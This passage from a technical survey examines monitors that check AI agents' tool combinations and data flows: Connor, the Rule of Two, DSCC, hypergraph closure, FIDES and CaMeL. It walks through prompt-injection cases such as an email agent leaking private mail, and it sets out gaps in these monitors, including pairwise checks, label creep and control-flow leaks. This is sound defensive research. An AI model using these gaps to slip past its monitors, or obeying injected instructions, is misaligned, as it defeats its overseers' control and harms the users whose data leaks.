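2. A language model reads each tool's description and separates the tool's stated purpose from any instructions planted there for the agent.
3. Connor runs the server with a test agent that also has 13 common tools, such as reading files and running commands. It generates user requests that should cause the agent to call the server's tools.
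4. After each step, it examines the code that ran and the actions so far, and judges whether they depart from the stated purpose.

Connor reached an F1 score of 94.6% on the researchers' own test collection, ahead of three existing detectors. It also found two malicious servers among 1,672 from public marketplaces. It may have missed others, but if malicious servers are anywhere near that rare, false alarms become the main difficulty. A detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless servers would raise about 17 false alarms alongside the two correct ones.

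Connor compares a tool's behaviour with its stated purpose. If a tool openly offers to run any command, almost nothing it does would count as a departure from that purpose. Even a perfect detector of malicious tools would pass both of Email-Bot's tools, because neither is malicious, so the monitor still needs the record of their capabilities.

### Tools that change after approval

Suppose the developer of Email-Bot's sending tool releases an update that secretly copies every message to an outside address. The monitor's record was correct when somebody approved the tool, but it is now wrong.

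Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that a server which supports change notices send one to subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. Since July 2026, a server must indicate how long a client can treat the list as fresh, which is five minutes in the standard's example. The list can vary with the credentials in the request, so a monitor should fetch it with the agent's credentials or it may examine a different set of tools. None of these measures reveals a change to a tool's code if its definition stays the same. The sending tool, for example, could behave differently while keeping its name, description and arguments.

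Version pinning guards against changes in a plugin's code. The harness installs one exact release and keeps it until somebody approves another, so the evidence from the original review still applies. The secret copying would never reach a pinned Email-Bot, but security fixes would also have to wait for approval. Pinning fails if the approved program downloads more code while it runs, which is one of the 13 behaviours in Hu and colleagues' collection. It also doesn't work for a tool on a remote server, where the developer decides which version runs.

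Re-checking a tool's definition can catch some of what pinning misses. The monitor stores a fingerprint of each approved definition, which is a short code computed from its full text, and computes it again whenever it fetches the list. If the two differ, the monitor can block the tool until somebody reviews the change. This would catch a new argument or an instruction slipped into the description, but it would miss the secret copies, because the sending tool's definition never changed. To catch those, somebody would have to repeat the trial runs or watch the tool in use. Huang and colleagues designed Connor to also run alongside a real agent and check each step against the tool's stated purpose, but it needs the server's code and supports only servers that run on the user's own computer. If the sending tool runs on the developer's server, the extra copy can leave from there without passing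 through anything the monitor can see.

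## Checking a new tool against those already active

Once a monitor has a record of each tool's capabilities, it can check a new tool against those already active and flag an unsafe combination before the agent makes a call.

### The simplest check

The simplest method needs a list of forbidden sets of capabilities and a running record of the capabilities the agent has had in the session. When a tool is about to become active, the monitor takes these steps:

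1. It adds the new tool's capabilities to the record.
2. It looks for a forbidden set whose members are now all in the record.
3. If it finds one, it flags the tool. Otherwise the tool becomes active.

The monitor flags a tool t if some forbidden set of capabilities F satisfies F ⊆ K ∪ c(t), where K is the set of capabilities in the record and c(t) is the set that t supplies.

Meta's Rule of Two gives a policy with one forbidden set, {A, B, C}, where A stands for untrustworthy inputs, B for private data or sensitive systems, and C for changing state or communicating externally. Suppose an agent starts with no tools and gains three:

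| Tool activated | Capabilities it supplies | Record afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar reader | B | B | Allowed |
| Web search | A | A, B | Allowed |
| Mail sender | C | A, B, C | Flagged |

The table assumes that only the owner can add calendar entries and that the search tool contacts only a trusted search provider. If strangers can send invitations, the calendar reader supplies A as well. If the search tool can open any web address, it also supplies C, because Willison counts any web request as a way to carry data out. The monitor would then flag the search tool as soon as it joined the calendar reader.

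The monitor always flags whichever of the three tools is added last. If the mail sender came first, the monitor would flag the calendar reader or the web search instead. A flag therefore identifies an unsafe combination, but it isn't evidence that the newest tool is the most dangerous of the three.

Email-Bot needs only two tools to combine A, B and C. Its mail reader opens messages from strangers (A) and exposes the owner's private mail (B), and its mail sender adds C. A monitor that allowed any two tools would miss this combination.

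Once the agent has used a tool that supplies A or B, the monitor should keep that letter in its record until the session ends, even if the tool is removed. Suppose the owner disconnects the web search and then adds the mail sender. If the monitor has deleted A from its record, it will allow the mail sender, although a malicious page may still be in the agent's context. The monitor can usually delete C when the last tool that supplies it is removed, unless the agent has left something running, such as a rule that forwards incoming mail.

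Meta allows a switch of this kind. An agent can start with A and C to browse the internet, then lose C, its ability to communicate, and gain B, access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, and Meta doesn't detail how to make it safe. The monitor would record the session as {A, C}, then {A}, then {A, B}, and never as all three together.

### Older checks of the same kind

Organisations have long used similar rules for their employees. Under role-based access control, people receive permissions through roles, such as cashier or accountant, and activate some of those roles in each session. The standard that Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001) proposed for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a rule called dynamic separation of duty. The rule applies to a set of roles and a number n of at least 2, and prevents a user from activating n or more of those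 roles in one session. A company could use it to let an employee request expenditures in one session and approve them in another, but not do both in the same session.

The Rule of Two has exactly this form, with A, B and C in place of the roles and n = 3. The form is also compact, since one rule with ten roles and n = 2 replaces a list of 45 forbidden pairs.

Separating two duties by session works differently for agents than for people, because an employee remembers the last session, while an agent with a fresh context does not unless it has saved notes. Meta's rule does not make clear whether an agent "changes state" when it writes to its own memory, a question a security blog raised the day after the rule appeared. This matters because an agent could save private data to a notes file in one session and read it in another that has an outbound tool, so the two sessions together could break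 the rule even if each one satisfied it.

In 2009, William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel proposed Kirin, which applied forbidden sets to Android phones. When a user installed an app, Kirin compared the permissions it requested with a short list of rules. One rule rejected any app that could detect phone calls, record audio and use the internet, because such an app could record calls and send them to someone else. Kirin checked each app by itself, which made sense because apps mostly work separately. An agent's tools all add their output to one context, so a monitor has to combine their capabilities before it applies the same kind of rule.

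### Objections to the Rule of Two

Willison praised the Rule of Two in a November 2025 post, then added an objection to the same post. Meta's diagram labelled every overlap between two properties "safe", but Willison pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change state (C) may do harm without access to private data. He saw no way to add an exception for that pair without making the rule more complicated.

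Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system. An agent without B can freely write to and communicate with systems, but only those that don't matter to the user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

This reply answers Willison's objection, but it makes the tools harder to label. A mail sender that uses the owner's account acts on a system that matters to the owner. Meta's post mentions that an attacker might make Email-Bot send phishing messages to the owner's friends. On Ayzenberg's reading, the sender supplies B as well as C, so pairing it with a web search completes the forbidden set. A monitor that labels the sender with only C would allow that pair.

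The rule also misses harms that need fewer than three properties, such as the calendar agent's leak. The phishing campaign that Barracuda described needed no outbound tool, because the harm came from a misleading summary that the owner read. Meta acknowledges this gap and lists misinformation in a reply among the less serious results of prompt injection that the rule doesn't address. The rule also doesn't cover hallucinations or excessive privileges.

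Meta concedes that some uses in high demand will be hard to fit within the rule, such as a background process that can't easily stop to ask for approval. Where the rule does fit, developers often restrict a property without removing it. In Meta's example, a travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, but the user must confirm every reservation or payment. The assistant can open web addresses from trusted sources but not ones it has constructed itself, which could contain stolen data.

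A monitor therefore has to label each tool according to how the developer has configured it. In Meta's scheme, a booking tool counts as C unless it always waits for the user's confirmation. Meta suggests that plugins could declare which of the scheme's properties they involve, so that developers would know whether a call will succeed, fail or need approval.

The three properties are also all-or-nothing. A payroll database and the canteen menu on a company's internal website might both count as private data, although a leak of the menu would hardly matter. A check that records degrees of sensitivity can treat the two differently.

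### Microsoft's Dynamic Security Control Compositor

In July 2026, Microsoft researchers proposed the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC) in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*. DSCC gives every tool a six-part policy, then combines the policies of all the tools in a session into one policy that is at least as strict as each of them.

| Part of a tool's policy | What it records | How DSCC combines it across tools |
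|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Whether each control allows, restricts or denies an operation | Takes the strictest level |
| Classification | The most sensitive data the tool handles, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted | Takes the highest level |
| Transmission prohibition | Whether the tool's data must stay inside the organisation | Applies to all if one tool has it |
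| Flow direction | Whether the tool sends data out, receives it, does both or works only internally | Checks whether any tool is outbound |
| Network zones | The parts of the network where the tool may run | Keeps only the zones that every tool permits |
| Session lifetime | The longest permitted session, 48 hours by default | Takes the shortest |

The controls come from a catalogue that NIST publishes. One of them, boundary protection, governs what crosses the edge of the organisation's network.

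DSCC combines the policies in four steps, and any step can reject the whole set of tools:

1. **Compatibility.** DSCC looks for policies that contradict each other outright. For example, one policy might forbid external transmission while another permits operation on the public internet.
2. **Controls.** For each control, it takes the strictest level that any tool declares. If two tools restrict an operation and a third denies it, the level becomes deny.
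3. **Data flow.** It finds the highest classification in the set and treats the whole session as that sensitive, because the agent might pass any tool's output to any other tool. It rejects the set if an outbound tool is present and either some tool prohibits external transmission or the classification is Confidential or higher. It also rejects the set if no network zone permits every tool.
4. **Denied controls.** It compares the results of the two previous steps. If an outbound tool is present and the classification is above Public, any control over boundaries or information flow at the deny level causes a rejection.

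DSCC has two modes, which differ only in the data-flow step. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must have a classification at least as high as the highest in the set. For instance, an Internal planning tool could not join a Confidential database tool. Taint mode skips this requirement, so the planning tool can process Confidential data. The data keeps its classification, however, so the other rules still prevent an outbound tool from joining.

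Suppose Email-Bot's inbox search is classified as Confidential and its outbound sender as Internal. Clearance mode rejects the pair because the sender lacks clearance for Confidential data. Taint mode would ignore the missing clearance but still reject the pair, because it combines Confidential data with an outbound tool. DSCC is stricter than the Rule of Two here because it does not check whether a stranger can reach the model. If the calendar agent's mail went through an outbound tool, DSCC would have stopped both the leak and the legitimate notices.

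However, the policy does not record whether a tool's output is trustworthy. The agent that downloads a malicious patch and runs it uses a web tool and the shell. In the test catalogue, the web tools are outbound and the shell handles Restricted data, so DSCC would keep them apart to prevent a leak. But a company might keep copies of public software packages on its own network. If the tool that fetches them is internal-only, taint mode would let it join the shell, even though a stranger may have written the package. A monitor that used DSCC would need a separate rule for untrusted text.

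### Why adding a tool can only tighten the result

DSCC combines numbers and levels with maximums and minimums, and network zones with an intersection, which keeps only what several sets have in common. Adding another item can raise a maximum but never lower it. It can lower a minimum but never raise it, and it can remove zones from an intersection but never add any. The result for a longer list of tools is therefore always at least as strict as the result for a shorter one:

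- classification after adding a tool = max(old classification, new tool's classification);
- session lifetime after adding a tool = min(old lifetime, new tool's lifetime);
- permitted zones after adding a tool = old zones ∩ new tool's zones.

For example, a session might be classified Internal, have a lifetime of 48 hours and be allowed to run in the office and test networks. The agent adds a database tool that is classified Confidential, has a lifetime of 24 hours and is allowed only in the office network. The session becomes Confidential, lasts at most 24 hours and must run in the office network. If the next tool is Public and allows 48 hours, none of those limits loosens.

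Adding a harmless-looking tool to a rejected set therefore can't make the set acceptable. The monitor also doesn't have to recheck the old tools when a new one arrives, because it can combine the new policy with the existing summary. Besides the limits that DSCC returns, the summary must record whether any earlier tool was outbound. Otherwise, a monitor could approve a web tool and then approve a Confidential file reader, with no record that the web tool can send data out.

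This part of DSCC is designed to run when a session receives its tools, but the same arithmetic suits an agent that loads tools on demand. It works less well when tools are removed. A maximum does not preserve the lower values it was computed from, so to relax the limits after a tool is removed, a monitor must recompute them from the remaining tools. Even then, it must keep the classification of any data the agent has already read.

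The paper suggests splitting a long workflow into smaller chains and checking each one separately. This is safe only if each chain inherits the classification of the data it receives. For example, an agent might summarise Confidential records in one chain and pass the summary to another that can upload files. DSCC can take the input's classification as a starting value, but it defaults to Public if none is supplied. The upload chain might then pass the check even though its input contains Confidential material.

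### What DSCC's block rates measure

The researchers tested this composition on a catalogue of 32 tools, of which 22 resembled those of a production coding agent and ten provided common functions such as email and database access. Several tools shared a policy, so there were only 16 policies. The researchers applied DSCC's rules to every pair and every group of three:

| Combinations of policies | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
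|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

According to the paper, these percentages reflect how the catalogue's policies are spread across classification levels and are not a property of the method. In clearance mode, tools can join only if they have the same classification, and 91 of the 95 blocked pairs failed because their classifications differed. The other four each combined the email policy with another Internal policy. If all 16 policies had shared one classification, the clearance requirement would have blocked nothing.

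Taint mode blocks 51 pairs. Of these, 36 combine one of the three policies for Public outbound tools with one of the 12 internal-only policies. The other 15 combine the email policy with each of the other policies. The email policy is the only one that is both outbound and Internal, and it sets boundary protection to deny. Read literally, the fourth step would reject the email tool even if it were the only tool in the session, so Email-Bot could not exist under this catalogue until somebody changed the email policy.

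The rates also don't measure how many attacks DSCC stops or how much useful work agents can finish. The researchers calculated them from the policies, without having an agent attempt any of these combinations. A high rate could mean that most of the combinations are dangerous or that the labels are too coarse. The paper uses three scenarios to illustrate the separate runtime phase, which tracks the sensitivity of the data an agent actually reads.

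The researchers defend a strict policy by arguing that if DSCC blocks legitimate work, somebody will notice and can correct the policy, but nobody can take back leaked data. This is a good reason to prefer some false alarms. It is less convincing when most combinations fail, because people then have a strong incentive to relax the labels. The researchers warn that developers tend to want the most permissive policy under which their tool runs smoothly. They would let developers write the policies but have a central security team set minimum classifications and audit the results. When DSCC rejects a set, it also reports which tool and control caused the rejection, so the team knows which policy to review.

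### Why checking pairs is not enough

A monitor that only compares the new tool with each active tool in turn can miss an unsafe combination, though it needs less computation than one that checks the whole set. For example, web search has A, the calendar reader has B and the mail sender has C. Any two of these tools satisfy the Rule of Two, but all three together break it.

DSCC's paper gives another example, based on network zones labelled A, B and C (unrelated to Meta's properties). One tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair of tools shares a zone, so each pair passes, but no zone permits all three, so DSCC has to reject the set. It therefore combines the policies of the whole set instead of relying on comparisons between pairs.

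In a footnote, the paper claims that zones are the only source of such failures, because for its other operators the results for pairs settle the result for any larger set. DSCC's own fourth step appears to contradict this. Take three tools in taint mode, with no restrictions on zones and no prohibitions on transmission:

- a web tool that is Public and outbound, and doesn't deny any control;
- a wiki tool that is Internal and internal-only, and doesn't deny any control either;
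- a formatting tool that is Public and internal-only, and sets boundary protection to deny.

The fourth step rejects a set if it contains an outbound tool, a classification above Public and a relevant control at the deny level. Here is how it applies to each combination when the session starts at Public:

| Combination | Outbound tool present | Classification above Public | Boundary protection at deny | Result |
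|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web and wiki | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |
| Web and formatting | Yes | No | Yes | Passes |
| Wiki and formatting | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rejected |

None of the earlier steps rejects any of these combinations, since the highest classification is only Internal. This counterexample comes from applying the published rules by hand. It does not appear in the paper, and the researchers' software might behave differently. It works only in taint mode, because clearance mode would already reject the web and wiki tools for having different classifications.

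The footnote's claim about the maximum holds when a rule depends on one maximum alone. But the fourth step requires three conditions to hold together, and a different tool can supply each one. In general, a rule with n conditions can be broken for the first time when the nth tool is added. A monitor that checks only pairs of tools is therefore reliable only if two tools are always enough to break any of its rules.

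The test catalogue contains no example of this. Its counts imply that, in both modes, DSCC permitted every triple whose three pairs it had permitted. In taint mode, 220 triples use only the 12 internal-only policies and one uses only the three Public ones, for a total of 221, the number that passed. Block rates were higher for triples than for pairs only because a triple contains three pairs, any of which can cause a rejection. Checking pairs alone would have given the right answer throughout this catalogue, but adding a tool like the formatting tool above could change that.

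### The cost of checking larger sets

A monitor that had to approve every combination of tools in advance would soon have too many to check. A catalogue of 32 tools has 496 pairs, 4,960 groups of three, and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, groups of all sizes, including the empty one. Each extra tool doubles that total.

A run-time monitor can avoid almost all this work because the agent has only one active set of tools at a time. When the agent activates a tool, the monitor merges the tool's labels into its summary and checks the result against its rules. Activating all 32 tools would take 32 such updates. With DSCC, each update compares a few levels and the 11 NIST controls that the catalogue uses, and intersects two lists of zones.

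Checking for forbidden sets also takes little computation, because many different groups of tools supply the same capabilities and the monitor doesn't need to distinguish between them. The Rule of Two has three properties, so the monitor's record can be in only eight states, however many tools there are. The eight capabilities in Wang and colleagues' ClawHub study allow 256 states, and a monitor can check the study's ten forbidden combinations almost instantly.

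This shortcut has a limit, because a list of labels doesn't show that two capabilities might create a third which neither tool has.

### Capabilities that create other capabilities

Suppose an agent can write files and run scripts that are already on the computer. It can then write a program and run it. If the computer has a network connection, the program could send data out, even though none of the tools has an outbound label. A monitor would have to work out these consequences before comparing the agent's capabilities with the forbidden sets.

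Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes how to check a new tool against those already active using a hypergraph. In an ordinary graph, an arrow leads from one item to another, but a hypergraph arrow can start from several items and applies only when all of them are present. It can therefore express the rule that an agent able to both write files and run scripts can also run new programs. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the agent can reach from that set by applying such rules repeatedly.

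For the agent above, which can also read private files, the rules might be:

- writing files and running scripts make it possible to run new programs;
- running new programs with a network connection makes it possible to send data out;
- reading private files and sending data out make a leak possible, which the policy forbids.

The monitor starts with the agent's four current capabilities: reading private files, writing files, running scripts and connecting to a network. In the first round it adds running new programs, which lets it add sending data out in the second round and the forbidden leak in the third. If any of the four were missing, the closure would not include the leak. The monitor can therefore flag whichever tool completes the set, even if that tool looks harmless.

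Spera's central example is much smaller, with three nodes, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, under which u₁ and u₂ together produce the forbidden capability f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot reach f, but combining their capabilities gives the closure {u₁, u₂, f}. Two agents that are safe individually can therefore be unsafe when combined. Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method, presents this as the first formal proof for systems of AI capabilities, but accepts that related results are long established in logic and security.

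The paper states that "pairwise" graphs, in which every arrow starts from a single capability, cannot represent this failure. A plain list of forbidden pairs would catch the example if somebody knew to include {u₁, u₂}. Closure becomes more useful over several steps, as in the file example, where a flat list would need a forbidden set of all four starting capabilities. But somebody still has to supply the rules. If nobody records that writing files and running scripts allows new programs, the closure stops there and the monitor detects no danger.

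Computing a closure is fast. The algorithm counts the requirements each rule is still missing. Whenever the agent gains a capability, the algorithm subtracts one from the count of each rule that requires it, and a rule applies when its count reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k requirements each, the running time grows in proportion to n + mk. A hundred rules with three requirements each would need at most 300 subtractions, so a monitor could repeat the calculation for every new tool.

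Some of Spera's other mathematical results look wrong as stated. One concerns minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one member is removed. A program can check whether a given set is one of these by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out, which takes 11 quick calculations for a set of ten capabilities. Spera claims instead that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is likely to exist.

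Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take a lot of computation because there may be a huge number of them. If a forbidden action needs ten ingredients and each can come from either of two tools, the 20 tools form 1,024 minimal unsafe sets. Spera proposes computing the list in advance so that later checks only need to consult it. A monitor that computes the closure of the current active set doesn't need the list.

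Spera also claims that detecting whether any new capability emerges from a combination is P-complete, which would suggest that running many processors in parallel could not speed it up much. This is doubtful too, because a program can first follow only the rules with a single requirement, and then check whether any one rule with several requirements yields anything new. Another theorem holds that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The three-node example contradicts this, since u₂ adds only itself to an empty set but adds both itself and f to a set containing u₁. None of these problems affects the closure algorithm.

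The paper also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use tasks, from two public benchmarks, contained a step that depended on several capabilities together. In one benchmark, an automated rule identified these dependencies and two people checked a tenth of the sample, while the other benchmark came with labels. The figure suggests that monitors will often encounter capabilities that work only in combination, but it doesn't measure how often those combinations are unsafe. Spera's example of a trip to Paris includes a harmless dependency of this kind, since the agent needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary.

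## Following data and trust through a session

A check on the active set depends on what an agent could do with its tools. Email-Bot fails this check once it has both its mail reader and its sender, even if the owner only wants to confirm a lunch. A monitor could instead record what the agent has done in the session. It would let Email-Bot confirm the lunch but block it from sending anything after it had opened a stranger's message and searched the private mail.

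The check on the active set blocks combinations the agent might never have used. The check on history applies only after the agent has touched sensitive or untrusted data, so it allows more work. However, it can stop the agent halfway through a job, and it is reliable only if the monitor can determine how sensitive and trustworthy each piece of data is.

### Toxic flow analysis

Toxic flow analysis adds the order of tool calls to a check on the active set. Invariant Labs (2025) published the method in July 2025, a month after the security company Snyk announced that it was acquiring the firm. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps:

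1. Build a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. The graph also records how far to trust each tool, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could act as a sink, through which data can leave.
2. Find the sequences that would cause a security violation, and score them.

In Email-Bot's graph, the mail reader is a source of both private data and untrusted text, the sender is a sink, and the path from the reader to the sender is a toxic flow. Most agents can call their tools in any order, so their graphs will contain nearly every path that the active set allows. The scores therefore have to separate serious dangers from unlikely ones. Neither company's announcement explains how the method calculates the scores or gives any test results.

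The companies say that the method can also use live data from agents in production, but the preview they released was a command in a scanner called MCP-scan. It examined the MCP servers installed for applications such as Cursor and Claude Desktop, then produced a report. A user could act on that report before starting an agent, but the announcements do not describe the preview following a session or stopping a call. In November 2025, the consultancy Thoughtworks rated the method "Assess" in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) and described it as "still in its early stages".

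### Labels and how they combine

To follow data through a session, a monitor can use information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. The monitor attaches a label to each piece of data, gives a label to anything derived from it, and checks the labels before a tool call takes effect. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted it to agents with labels for two properties:

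- Confidentiality, which can be a simple choice between public and secret or a list of the people who may read the data.
- Integrity, which is trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written or altered the data.

A model's output could depend on anything in its context, so the monitor normally gives the output the strictest combination of all the labels there. This combination is called a join, written ⊔. Joining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. For lists of readers, the join keeps only the people on every list, so {owner, bank} ⊔ {owner, spammer} = {owner}.

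Here is how the labels change during the Email-Bot theft, if the inbox search finds a letter from the owner's bank:

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for a summary | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| Email-Bot reads the spam | Untrusted, for owner and spammer | Untrusted, for owner and spammer |
| Email-Bot finds the bank's letter | Trusted, for owner and bank | Untrusted, for owner only |

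Costa and colleagues give two rules for deciding whether a call may proceed. The first allows a call with consequences, such as sending a message or changing a record, only if the context and all the arguments are trusted. The second allows a call to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The theft breaks both rules, because the context is untrusted and the attacker is not allowed to read the bank's letter.

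The calendar agent that disclosed a medical appointment broke only the second rule. Its context was trusted because nobody had tampered with its data, but the colleagues were not permitted to read the appointment. Enforcing both rules would stop that leak. A later paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), allows an outbound call if it satisfies either rule. This lets owners deliberately share their own private data, but it would also permit the calendar agent's leak.

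The timing of the check also matters because some tools read and send data in a single call, such as one that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to a lawyer. A monitor that checks only the labels already in the context will allow this call, because the ledger's label is added only after the email has gone. The monitor in *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding the label that the tool is expected to produce before deciding whether to allow the call. It then checks the actual output before that output enters the context, in case the tool returned something its developer hadn't declared.

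### DSCC's runtime phase

Microsoft's DSCC, whose first phase combines the policies of a session's tools, has a second phase that tracks the data the agent reads. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* gives the session a record with two parts, a classification level C and a flag φ that is 1 if the data must stay inside the organisation. When the agent opens a file or queries a database, DSCC looks up that item in a catalogue and updates the record:

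- C after the access = max(C before, the item's classification);
- φ after the access = max(φ before, the item's flag).

Neither value can fall before the session ends. The paper's main example is an agent that analyses data for a company:

| Agent's action | Label of the data | Session's record afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads public documents | Public | Public | Allowed |
| Queries product prices | Public | Public | Allowed |
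| Queries employees' salaries | Confidential, must stay inside | Confidential, must stay inside | Allowed |
| Tries to upload to the cloud | None | Confidential, must stay inside | Refused |

DSCC allows the salary query because the database tool has clearance for Confidential data. It refuses the upload because the session now contains data that must stay inside, and the upload tool is outbound. It also revokes the session, so the agent cannot call any more tools, even harmless ones.

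The researchers demonstrated this phase on only three scenarios. In the other two, an agent that had read only public data was allowed to post to Slack, and one that had opened a restricted legal memo was blocked from contacting an outside service. These scenarios illustrate the rules but do not measure how often DSCC would catch a leak or interrupt legitimate work.

Taken literally, the published rules would also have stopped the salary example earlier. In both clearance and taint mode, the first phase rejects any session that combines the catalogue's database tool with its cloud upload, so the agent would never have started. The salary query itself should have triggered a runtime rule that revokes a session when the agent accesses data that must stay inside while the session includes an outbound tool. The runtime phase is more useful when an item is more sensitive than its tool's policy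 suggests, as when a tool labelled Public opens a misfiled confidential document. Even then, as worded, the runtime rules depend on the flag and not the classification, so they could miss confidential data that nobody has flagged.

### FIDES

DSCC keeps one record for the whole session. Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, labels individual messages and fields, and tries to keep untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the tools. When a tool returns text that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. Email-Bot could forward three new messages to its owner this way, and an instruction hidden in them could not influence the decision to send.

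Some tasks depend on what the text says. For these, FIDES has a second, quarantined model, which can read the variable but cannot call tools. Suppose the owner wants Email-Bot to check the new mail for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

1. The planner calls the mail reader, and FIDES stores the messages in a variable.
2. The planner has the quarantined model check for a meeting request, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
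3. The planner looks at the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The answer in step 2 comes from untrusted text, but a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it. A malicious message could still cause the quarantined model to report a meeting that doesn't exist, but it could not make the planner search the inbox and send out the results.

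Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and a set of planted injections. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them, and the number of genuine successes when somebody was:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
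| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

The label checks stopped every attack with or without FIDES, but they also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. The hidden variables recovered some of that loss, raising completion by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with OpenAI's o1 model. FIDES with GPT-4o still completed far fewer tasks than the unguarded agent. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the monitor cannot distinguish from an injection. On travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with the same checks because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

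The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field where the benchmark plants an attack. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data would not know in advance where attacks will come from. Frontier models also now resist AgentDojo's injections without any defence, which is why Kravchenko and colleagues left the benchmark out of their tests.

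FIDES also does not cover information that an agent reveals through its choice of actions. An agent might read a secret takeover plan and then book a flight to the target company's city. The booking contains no text from the plan, but anyone who sees it may guess the plan. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every visible action once the agent has read a secret. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) found signs of the problem in its own set of 400 test scenarios, where FIDES missed 23 of the 40 cases in which information passed through the agent's control flow. FIDES also raised a false alarm in 94 of the 140 cases in which nothing passed from source to sink. The paper's own detector, NeuroTaint, missed three of the 40 and raised one false alarm, but its developers also built the test.

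Kolluri and colleagues, from much the same Microsoft team, object to judging FIDES by completed tasks alone. An ordinary agent is safe only if a person approves its risky actions, but benchmarks count its finished tasks without counting those approvals. The researchers propose counting how many approvals each agent needs. Their successor to FIDES, Prudentia, shows the planner the labels and policies so it can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions overall.

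### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets the possible tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the environment, and writes a program that contains every tool call the agent may make. A quarantined model processes whatever the tools return. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, but it cannot add one. If the owner asks Email-Bot for a summary of the morning's mail, the program has no step that sends mail to anyone else, and the spam cannot add that step.

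An attacker may still be able to corrupt the data inside a valid plan. If the owner asks Email-Bot to send a report to the address in a client's latest email, the plan must include a sending step, and a forged email could supply the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore also needs data-flow policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL labels inputs by where they came from and checks the policies when each tool call runs. The program is written in a restricted form of Python, and Python's flexible features make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

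Some requests can't be planned fully in advance. If the owner asks Email-Bot to complete whatever is on today's to-do list, the planner must read the list before it can write the necessary steps. FIDES lets the planner open a variable in such cases, but this taints its context. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. FIDES's own results with GPT-4o show a larger drop.

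With CaMeL, a monitor can examine what the agent is going to do, as well as what it could do or has done. *CaMeLoT* (2026) translates written policies into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, and checks the whole plan against those rules before it runs. A rule might forbid any upload after a salary query. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) drops the division between planner and executor. Its system, TACIT, uses a programming language's type system to control where data can flow, and it completed roughly as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. The benchmark counted one successful attack against TACIT, but the agent had booked the right hotel and had only quoted reviews that recommended a different one.

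### Label creep

Each join either leaves a label unchanged or tightens it, so a long session tends to become more and more restricted, an effect called label creep. After Email-Bot has opened one message from a stranger, its context is untrusted, and a strict monitor will refuse every reply for the rest of the session. If it has also read mail from the bank, a friend and an employer, the owner may be the only person allowed to read its output. Kravchenko and colleagues show that reading more data can never lift such a restriction.

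The calendar agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its context contains both the medical appointment and the meeting with Bob, so the join leaves the user as the only permitted reader, and the monitor blocks even a harmless note asking Bob to meet at three.

One remedy is to label each item separately and hide those the agent doesn't need. Doshi and colleagues suggest masking unrelated events before the calendar agent writes its email. If the context then contains only the meeting and its new time, Bob is a permitted reader and the agent can send the email. Labeling is easy when a tool returns separate fields but much harder once a model has mixed them, because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, a model's context is a single stream of tokens with no obvious units to label.

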